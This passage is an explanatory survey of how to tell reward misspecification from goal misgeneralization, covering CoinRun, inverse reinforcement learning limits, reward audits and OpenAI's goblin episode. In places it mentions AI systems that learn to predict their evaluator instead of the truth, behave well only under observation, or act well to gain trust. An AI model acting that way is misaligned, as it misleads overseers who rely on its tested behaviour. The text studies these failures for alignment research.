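An investigator can separate the two explanations by retraining the agent with the same reward and learner but with the coins scattered across the training levels. An agent rewarded for reaching the right end will still run right, while one rewarded for collecting the coin can now earn more by looking for it, and will usually learn to do so. In the CoinRun game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and their agent then found coins placed anywhere. A reward for reaching the end of the level would be unlikely to teach an agent to do that, so even someone who had never seen the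 game's code could infer from these results that the reward was probably for the coin.

The opposite result would be harder to interpret. An agent that kept running to the right after such training might have the wrong reward, or a bias too strong for a few scattered coins to overcome. Koopmans's two conditions also apply. First, the change must make the candidate rewards disagree in training. Repainting the corridor walls would fail this condition, just as rain would if it did not affect supply. Second, the change must leave the reward rule unchanged. This is easy to guarantee when the reward is a few lines of code, but human raters may apply different standards once the material they judge changes.

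### Coded rewards and human raters

In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. Anyone with that rule can score any episode as the training program would have, even in levels made after training. The score definition is therefore easy to apply whenever the designers wrote the reward as code and kept a copy.

Human raters leave behind only their verdicts on the answers they saw, without a rule for judging new ones. An investigator can ask raters about a new case, but by then they may have different instructions or know that the case led to a scandal, or the company may have hired different people. Their answers are therefore fallible evidence of what the reward would have been.

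Raters can also lack the information they need. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system could have learned to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say. The two goals differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that as long as the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the system can learn, every agent that performs optimally will predict the evaluator.

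Suppose the system now approves code with a hidden fault. This is objective misspecification under the score definition, because the engineer would have approved the code too, but goal misgeneralization under the feedback definition, because every label in training was correct. The two definitions also disagreed about InstructGPT's shoplifting advice. Without access to the engineer, the investigator could not even establish whether the faulty approval counts as misspecification under the score definition.

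A reward model, which many developers train to imitate their raters, can score any input, as a reward function written in code can. If the model supplied the rewards in training, its score is the one the score definition refers to. But the model may itself have generalized badly from the ratings, so a high score for bad behaviour doesn't show whether the raters would have approved of it.

The reward is also least reliable in the situations that matter most for diagnosis. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method that relies on distinguishing levels, in which the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in those levels, but the paper acknowledges that real reward functions may be misspecified in such corner cases. Designers can easily miss such an error because a wrong reward and a right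 one give the same scores in ordinary levels.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Researchers face a closely related problem when they use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want, represented as a reward, from what they do. The technique usually assumes that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a task will take. A student who misses a deadline may have wanted to meet it but planned badly, or may never have cared about it.

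Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's planner from their reward. A planner p is any function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. It covers all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, to give the observer every advantage.

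They first prove that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To see this, let p be the planner that ignores its reward and always returns π. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward. Suppose an assistant tries to serve a person whose reward could be anything. Whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much value as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

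The planner here corresponds to the learner in the corridor example. Each turns a reward into a policy, and a change in the planner or learner can compensate for a change in the reward. But a person's reward is a hypothesis about their mind, whereas a training reward is a historical fact that developers can document by keeping the code and logs. The theorem is therefore less discouraging for someone diagnosing an AI failure with good records, though it applies almost directly without them.

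### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy. For the agent that always walks right in the corridor, the pairs are as follows.

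| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Walks right whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right, otherwise 0 | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right, otherwise 0 | The agent hates what it does and always chooses the worst action |

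All three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes only a short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few more instructions. This argument assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short, since a language designed for the purpose could make any chosen pair look simple.

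Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible account of a person to be more complex than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is and give supporting arguments, but they don't prove it. A sensible account must include the exact strength of each bias and the reason irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes.

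This part of the argument is open to challenge, because a complex account may be the shortest way to generate complex behaviour. The length of the sensible account therefore does not show that a shorter one exists. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which many scientists would reject.

A further result does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits a policy, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. A person who competently seeks happiness behaves exactly like one who seeks misery but plans as if seeking happiness. These descriptions give opposite accounts of what the person wants, yet the second is longer by only two minus signs. A strict rule of choosing the shorter description might favour the first, but only because of that small difference in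 length.

In CoinRun, an investigator who knew only the agent's behaviour and chose the simplest explanation would probably blame the reward, even though this is the standard example of a failure where the reward was right. A reward for reaching the right-hand end and a learner that maximises it are enough to explain the behaviour. The true explanation is more complex, because it needs a reward for the coin and also some feature of the network or its training that made running right easier to learn.

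### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour cannot establish these assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested some candidates on simulated agents with known biases. The agents moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning and used it to work out which squares the agents valued.

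Their basic assumption was that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily in each new environment, but it still can't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative. They therefore tried also assuming either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some of the tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network's inaccuracy as a planner reduced performance by far more than this improved it.

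The assumption of near-optimality is misleading when diagnosing AI failures, though it is tempting when inferring human preferences. Anyone who assumes that a learner maximises its training reward in every situation has ruled out goal misgeneralization and must count every competent failure as objective misspecification, whatever the evidence. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against this mistake of reaching a definite answer by excluding the alternative in advance.

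Even an optimal agent's behaviour in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that always picks the treatment it expects to work best and correctly predicts the results of each treatment in its training environment. They describe two models of the world that the AI could have learned, both of which match all of those results. Suppose a second drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 percent of cases and the second in 80 percent, so the AI chooses the second. Under the other, the rates are 80 and 40 percent, so it chooses the first. An observer who saw an unexpected choice might blame a wrong goal when the cause was a wrong belief. Bellot and colleagues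 derive bounds on what such an agent could prefer, but in this example the bounds rule out neither treatment.

The assumption that the reward is known in some tasks is more promising for AI developers than for researchers who study human behaviour, because developers can create such tasks. They can train the same kind of network, with the same algorithm, on rewards they wrote themselves, and observe which proxies it tends to learn. This gives them evidence about the learner that does not come from the failure under investigation. The evidence applies to that failure only if the learner has similar biases in both settings. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues thought this was reasonable for variations of one task but doubtful for different tasks. A small test environment may be a very different task from the one in which a large model failed.

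## What behaviour reveals about a learned goal

Behaviour provides evidence about what a system's goal is, but it cannot by itself show how the system acquired that goal. An investigator who knows the goal can predict further failures and compare the goal with the training reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, applies to trained AI systems as well as to people. For an AI system, the inferred reward describes what the system pursues, which may differ from what developers rewarded in training.

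Inferring a learned goal from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without one, behaviour places no restriction on the reward. Most researchers assume either that the agent always chooses the best action, or that it makes mistakes but makes serious ones less often. Under either assumption, behaviour narrows the learned goal to a set of candidates.

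### Two kinds of ambiguity

Some candidate reward functions are just different ways of writing the same goal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call this representational unidentifiability. Multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is best. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore has the same goal as one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh remove the ambiguity by rescaling each reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They also set aside the constant reward function, which gives every state the same value. It fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out.

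Some candidate goals predict the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. They imagine an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

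Only experimental unidentifiability matters for attributing a failure. The diagnosis depends on whether the CoinRun agent learned to "get the coin" or "run to the right-hand end", and these goals lead to different behaviour once someone moves the coin. The units an investigator uses to express either goal don't affect the diagnosis.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another can remove this ambiguity almost entirely. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another. A single experiment can test many pairs of states and halve the number of candidates for the best state, so seven experiments are enough to find the best of 100. A similar search finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst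 states. The odds at which it switches show how much it values that state.

Real experimenters have less control. In simulations on grids of 100 squares, Amin and Singh changed the grids only by building walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the most accurate of many attempts misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points on average.

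The method also assumes that the agent plans perfectly in every new maze, a risky assumption for a trained network. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Someone who assumed perfect planning would have concluded that its goal was to be there.

### Which rewards produce the same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to work out what a data source leaves ambiguous. It treats the source as a function f from rewards to data, such as the agent's policy or a collection of its recorded runs. If the agent's true reward is R, unlimited data from the source reveal only f(R), so the source's ambiguity is the set of all rewards R′ for which f(R′) = f(R).

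Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. Let g(R) be the answer to some question about an agent with reward R, such as what it would do in a new situation. The data are enough to answer the question if g(R) is the same for every R consistent with them.

For example, a delivery robot has three states, the depot, a shop and the customer. From the depot, it can drive straight to the customer or go to the shop. From the shop, it can only go to the customer, where the episode ends. Its discount factor γ is 0.5, so each step of delay halves the value of a reward. An investigator sees the robot always drive straight to the customer and considers three goals it might have.

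| Possible goal | Drive straight to customer | Go to shop | Deliver from shop | Total value of going via the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: only deliveries matter | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Gift: a delivery with a gift is better, but fetching the gift has a cost | 4 | −1 | 6 | −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2 |
| Browsing: visiting the shop is worthwhile in itself | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 |

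Driving straight to the customer is worth 4 under all three goals, more than going via the shop, so the robot's behaviour is consistent with each of them.

The gift goal is a version of the delivery goal after potential shaping, the kind of change to a reward that leaves the best policy alone. Its formula is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the action a leads from state s to state s′. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state and is zero where the episode ends. Setting Φ to −2 at the shop and 0 elsewhere turns the delivery goal into the gift goal. The trip to the shop becomes worth 1 point less and the delivery from the shop 2 points more, and discounting makes these changes cancel.

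The browsing goal makes going via the shop more valuable overall, so it is not a shaped version of the delivery goal, but the best action is the same under both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change optimality-preserving and prove that one cannot detect it from the policy of a perfectly rational agent.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how close its options are in value. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)). A(s, a) is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones, by the amount of value the agent would lose, and β measures how reliably the agent avoids losses. If β is 1, the robot drives straight to the customer 88 percent of the time under both the delivery goal and the gift goal, but only 62 percent under the browsing goal.

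| Change to the reward | Always chooses the best action | Boltzmann-rational, with β known |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Cannot be detected | Cannot be detected |
| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average | Cannot be detected | Cannot be detected |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Cannot be detected | Can be detected |
| Other changes that leave the best actions alone | Cannot be detected | Can be detected |

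The advantage depends on knowing β. If every reward under the delivery goal is doubled, the robot drives straight to the customer 98 percent of the time instead of 88, but halving β at the same time brings this back to 88 percent.

These results assume that the investigator knows the agent's whole policy. Recordings of an agent that always acts optimally provide less information, because they barely constrain the reward in states the agent never visits. Many logs of deployed systems have this gap, since they contain little data about rare situations.

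### Changing the environment or the discount

Observing the same agent under new conditions can only shrink the set of candidate rewards, because the true reward has to fit every observation. Suppose that after each delivery from the shop, there is now a 90 percent chance that a repeat order puts the robot back at the shop with another delivery to make. Or suppose instead that the robot becomes more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. In both cases, driving straight to the customer is still worth 4.

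| Possible goal | Value of the shop route with repeat orders | Value of the shop route with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 3.6: drives straight to customer | 3.6: drives straight to customer |
| Gift | 4.5: goes to shop | 4.4: goes to shop |
| Browsing | 5.1: goes to shop | 5.1: goes to shop |

Either change distinguishes the delivery goal from the other two. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes general results for both changes. Cao and colleagues proved that observing a noisy agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies its reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies their rewards and discount factors.

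The test with repeat orders works only if the reward for each action stays the same when its consequences change. If rewards can also depend on where an action leads, the shaping formula gives 5 points for a delivery from the shop that brings a repeat order and 6 for one that does not. Under this version of the gift goal, the shop route is worth 3.6, the same as under the delivery goal. Potential shaping of this kind preserves the best policy under any dynamics, so it doesn't affect predictions of what the robot will do after the dynamics change. Only a change in the discount factor would reveal the shaping.

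Other ambiguities do matter when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can depend on an action's outcome, then for every action whose consequences differ in the new environment, a reward can be found that fits all the old behaviour and gives that action any chosen value. The old behaviour therefore can't establish how the agent values those actions, so the investigator has to observe the agent in the new environment or assume that its reward has a simpler form.

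Repeated observation also requires the agent to understand what has changed. If a robot with the gift goal does not know about the repeat orders, it will keep driving straight to the customer, and an investigator will wrongly conclude that it has the delivery goal. Changing the discount factor is even harder with AI systems, because a developer cannot simply adjust it in a trained network, and two networks trained with different discount factors may have learned different goals.

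### What economists can predict without knowing preferences

In a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, economists infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions to predict how they would respond to a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so economists could not learn the effect of a lower one directly from past data. Instead, they inferred car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates.

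The method goes back to John Rust's work in 1987. It assumes that people always choose the best option, but that part of each option's value is invisible to the researcher. Under a standard assumption about the invisible part, the probability of each choice follows an exponential formula like the one for Boltzmann-rational agents. A choice that looks like a mistake may be a sensible response to something the researcher cannot see.

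Choice probabilities reveal only differences in value between actions. In a state with three actions, they provide two independent numbers, which are not enough to determine three payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 exactly what remains undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates their result in machine learning terms: two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities under the same dynamics and discount factor differ only by a potential that depends on the state.

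Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming the payoff of one action in every state. If they assume that the robot's trip to the shop is worth 0 and a delivery from there is worth 4, they will recover the delivery goal. If they assume −1 and 6, they will recover the gift goal. Both goals match the robot's choices perfectly but lead to different behaviour when repeat orders begin. For this reason, Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous".

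Sometimes the setting justifies an assumption about payoffs. In a study of people reading serial fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who quits gets a payoff of zero from then on. A similar assumption is hard to justify for an AI system. An investigator who assumed that a language model gets nothing from refusing a request, for instance, would be assuming part of what they want to discover.

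Rawat and Rust credit Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues with showing in 2021 that data can identify certain counterfactuals, meaning predictions about changed conditions, without identifying the payoffs. For example, if the robot's owner adds 3 points to the value of every trip to the shop, the shop route becomes worth 5 under both the delivery goal and the gift goal, so the robot should start going to the shop whichever goal it has. Adding the same known amount to both rewards leaves them differing only by potential shaping, so they still predict the same behaviour. The investigator can use the same data to predict the effect of the bonus but not the effect of the repeat orders.

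Someone investigating an AI failure may therefore not need to know the system's exact goal. If the system would misbehave in a certain situation under every remaining candidate goal, the investigator can act on that prediction without choosing among the candidates.

### When the agent is less rational than assumed

All of these inferences can fail if the investigator has the wrong model of how the agent turns goals into actions. Jueng's grid-world agent fell into pits because it had explored too little. An investigator who assumed perfect planning would have mistaken this capability failure for a strange goal, inferring that the agent valued a pit at more than the 5 points it earned there.

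Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no simple model can fully capture how human preferences produce behaviour. They therefore ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They cite earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. Freedman and colleagues also found that a wrong assumption about which options the agent had could sometimes be catastrophic.

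A mistake about how an agent values the future can reverse the conclusion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home. The agent discounts hyperbolically, as people often seem to, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

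An agent that replans at each step will therefore buy a membership and never use it. Standard methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, so the agent never changes its mind merely because time has passed. An investigator using such a method would have to conclude that the agent does not mind paying for a membership it will never use, although buying one loses it a point. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with non-exponential discounting, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Using the right model of discounting does not remove this limit.

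*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that in dynamic discrete choice models, the distribution researchers assume for payoffs they can't observe affects the preferences they estimate, and then affects the predictions they calculate from those preferences again. A good fit to past choices doesn't show that the assumption will give accurate predictions of new ones.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* points out that results about inferring rewards also typically assume that the agent's policy does not depend on how the investigator collects the data. If a language model behaves well only under observation, a method that relies on this assumption will infer the goal that fits its test behaviour, possibly with great confidence.

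### Attempts on language models

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, mostly small ones. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. It then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text from the trained models above toxic text from the original ones.

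The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. When the researchers used the inferred rewards to train new models, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent for the smaller model. Training with the original classifier reduced it to 6.7 percent. For the larger model, training with either reward reduced the probability only slightly, from 23.7 percent to just over 22 percent.

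The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the models' goals than they appear. The researchers contrasted non-toxic text with toxic text, which already assumes that the goal concerned toxicity. Training barely changed the larger model's toxicity, so the high accuracy of its inferred reward may come more from this contrast than from anything the model learned.

In the same experiment, eight of the rewards inferred for the smaller model performed similarly well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose, but it is a weakness for an investigator who wants to know which goal the model has.

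Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the ambiguity instead of settling on one answer. They give the same prompts to a language model before and after training against a toxicity classifier, and compare continuations of about 20 tokens. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's own representation of the text. They start with a broad probability distribution over the weights and update it in five rounds, each with new pairs of continuations. This gives them a range of plausible rewards with a probability for each.

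The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's continuation in 75 percent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 percent for one with 8 billion. In a second experiment, which used a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73 percent for both sizes.

Updating the distribution over several rounds made it much narrower than fitting it in one. For the smaller model, the logarithm of its spread fell from −196 to −897. But accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0 percent with one round and 75.2 percent with five. Bou and colleagues take the narrowing as evidence that the method reduces ambiguity. It does rule out many sets of weights, but it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of those particular features. If the model's real goal has another form, the distribution can become narrow around a wrong answer.

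In a more practical test, the researchers trained the original model with the inferred reward. The reward from the first round of updating was so poor that the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. The researchers also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and used uncertainty about the reward to identify the affected outputs. This method scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

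These results show that behaviour can reveal a usable version of a reward that researchers already know. Diagnosing goal misgeneralization is harder because the learned goal differs from the training reward. Neither experiment included a model known to have learned a different goal and to pursue it competently. Bou and colleagues treat each continuation as a single decision with no later consequences, which makes the calculation manageable but excludes any goal that involves planning ahead, such as behaving well now to gain trust.

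### From the goal to its cause

Even a method that identified a learned goal perfectly would not show whether the goal came from objective misspecification or goal misgeneralization, as with the agent in the corridor. Suppose we know that the delivery robot has the gift goal and that its owner did not care about gifts. The owner may have given extra reward for gifts in training, which would be objective misspecification. Or the owner may have rewarded every delivery equally but kept the shop closed throughout training, so that the robot's inductive bias led it to the gift goal, which would be goal misgeneralization. To tell which happened, the investigator has to find out what the owner rewarded.

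## Checking what the training signal rewarded

A developer who kept the training records can look up which behaviours training rewarded. This is called a reward audit, and it is a practical first step because it requires no new training. It shows whether the bad behaviour received more reward than the alternatives, which is most of the information needed to apply the feedback definition.

### How a reward audit works

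Rollouts are the model's complete attempts at training tasks. The auditor first compares the scores of saved rollouts that show the behaviour with those of other rollouts on the same task. The auditor then checks whether the behaviour became more common over training, and whether it did so only in conditions where the reward applied.

Scores should be compared within a task because training often compares them that way too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at each prompt and the algorithm reinforces those that score above their group's average. Comparing scores across tasks can suggest an incentive that did not exist. For example, suppose the reward ignores goblins, but the model mentions them more often in a task where its scores are higher. Pooling that task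 with a lower-scoring one would make it look as if the reward favoured goblins.

| Task | Attempts with a goblin | Attempts without one | Score of every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fantasy story | 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Answer a tax question | 1 | 7 | 0.4 |

Across both tasks, attempts with a goblin average a reward of 0.74 and attempts without one average 0.49. The gap arises only because stories score higher and more often contain a goblin. Within each task, every attempt scores the same, so including a goblin does not raise the reward.

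Two attempts at the same task can still differ in many ways. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be funnier or longer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of one feature by having a language model rewrite each answer. The model also makes stray changes, such as correcting typos, so the method uses one rewrite to change the feature and a second to change it back, then compares the two rewrites. For example, an answer with a goblin and a typo might score 0.70. A rewrite that removes both scores 0.68, and a second rewrite that puts only the goblin back scores 0.75. The original and the first rewrite differ by 0.02, but the two rewrites differ by 0.07, which is the estimated effect of the goblin alone. The method assumes that the stray changes are similar in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on whether the goblin is present.

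Training reinforces the whole answer, so if answers that mention goblins usually have a playful tone that the reward favours, the model will learn to mention goblins even though the word itself doesn't affect the reward. An auditor can detect this incentive with the comparison within tasks, then use the rewriting test to check whether the word itself raised the score, and therefore whether removing the word's effect on the reward would remove the incentive.

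Both comparisons depend on good records. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends saving every rollout with a separate score for each component of the reward, because the total doesn't show how the model earned it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports keeping such records and describes a fault that tests of its reward code could not catch. In a pilot run, one component never received the instruction it was supposed to check, so it returned zero every time without raising an error.

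The records should also show where each reward applied, since developers can be wrong about this. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the private reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of episodes.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit of a production model. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI checked for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

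A rise in misbehaviour after a launch suggests that the new model is responsible, but users or system prompts may have changed too, and the rise does not show what changed in the model's training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models.

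The next clue came after GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again. They were especially common among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option that instructed the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The ratio of mentions per response inside and outside that personality is therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78.

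Responses written with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses without it. This linked the mentions to the personality but did not show that a reward caused them. The difference could also have arisen because the personality's instruction invites whimsical language, as OpenAI acknowledged, or because people who choose a nerdy assistant ask about different things.

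OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher, and did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest audit that could produce 76.2 percent has 21 datasets, with 16 in favour of goblins. If the datasets were independent and the reward had no tendency either way, a result at least that lopsided in favour of goblins would occur about once in 75 audits. This evidence is stronger because the production data had already pointed to the Nerdy personality. It would be weak if OpenAI had instead tried dozens of rewards and reported the most striking one.

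Finally, OpenAI tracked creature mentions over training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward applied only with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. The absolute rise was probably much smaller without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they would have gone from about 1 to 2 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit of mentioning creatures had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

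OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality would by itself have cut goblin mentions by about two thirds, even if the model's weights had not changed, provided that its former users then saw goblins at the ordinary rate. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.5 an instruction in Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that banned goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An auditor who tracks only what users see could mistake the personality's retirement or the Codex instruction for a repair of the model.

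### One habit, two failures

A verbal tic is a very modest goal, but the goblin habit has the structure of both objective misspecification and goal misgeneralization. OpenAI wanted the Nerdy personality to be playful, not to fixate on goblins. Where the Nerdy reward applied, it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words, so that part of the failure is objective misspecification.

The spread of goblin mentions beyond the Nerdy condition is closer to goal misgeneralization. A model that learned only the rewarded behaviour would have mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt and kept its other answers unchanged. The model could not learn this restriction from the Nerdy reward, which was never applied to answers given without the prompt. Mentioning goblins everywhere therefore received the same reward as mentioning them only under the Nerdy prompt, and the model's inductive bias favoured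 the broader habit.

This classification assumes that the rewards for ordinary answers were neutral about goblins. OpenAI's finding that the Nerdy reward stood out makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. If a reward used across many ordinary conversations slightly favoured creature words, it could also have raised goblin mentions in those conversations. Running the same within-task comparison on each of the other rewards would test the assumption.

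The causal definition may classify the spread differently. If the habit would not have grown anywhere without the faulty Nerdy reward, then misspecification also caused the goblins in ordinary answers. Retraining without that reward could confirm this. Recording the faulty reward and the spread separately is still useful for repair, because correcting the reward removes the source of this habit but not the model's tendency to carry habits from one prompt to another. The next quirk that a specialised reward encourages may spread in the same way.

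### When a model's outputs become training data

The distinction becomes harder to maintain once developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which earlier models often write. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward for playful style favours some outputs with a verbal tic, the tic becomes more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts become fine-tuning examples. The model that imitates them becomes more likely to produce the tic, even when no one asks it to be nerdy.

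GPT-5.5 shows the difficulty. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause of this habit. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. Further investigation found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

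Example answers are also a training signal, because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate them, including any needless goblins. If an earlier model wrote those answers, its overgeneralization can become an error in its successor's training signal. An auditor who checked only the rewards used on GPT-5.5 might miss this, find nothing that favoured goblins, and blame generalization.

| Where the goblins appear | What training encouraged there | Likely failure |
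|---|---|---|
| Answers with the Nerdy prompt | Creature words, through the Nerdy reward | Objective misspecification |
| Ordinary answers, before any reuse of outputs | Nothing that favoured creature words, if the other rewards were neutral | Goal misgeneralization |
| Ordinary answers from a model trained on reused outputs | Creature words, through the examples it imitated | Objective misspecification, perhaps with some generalization |

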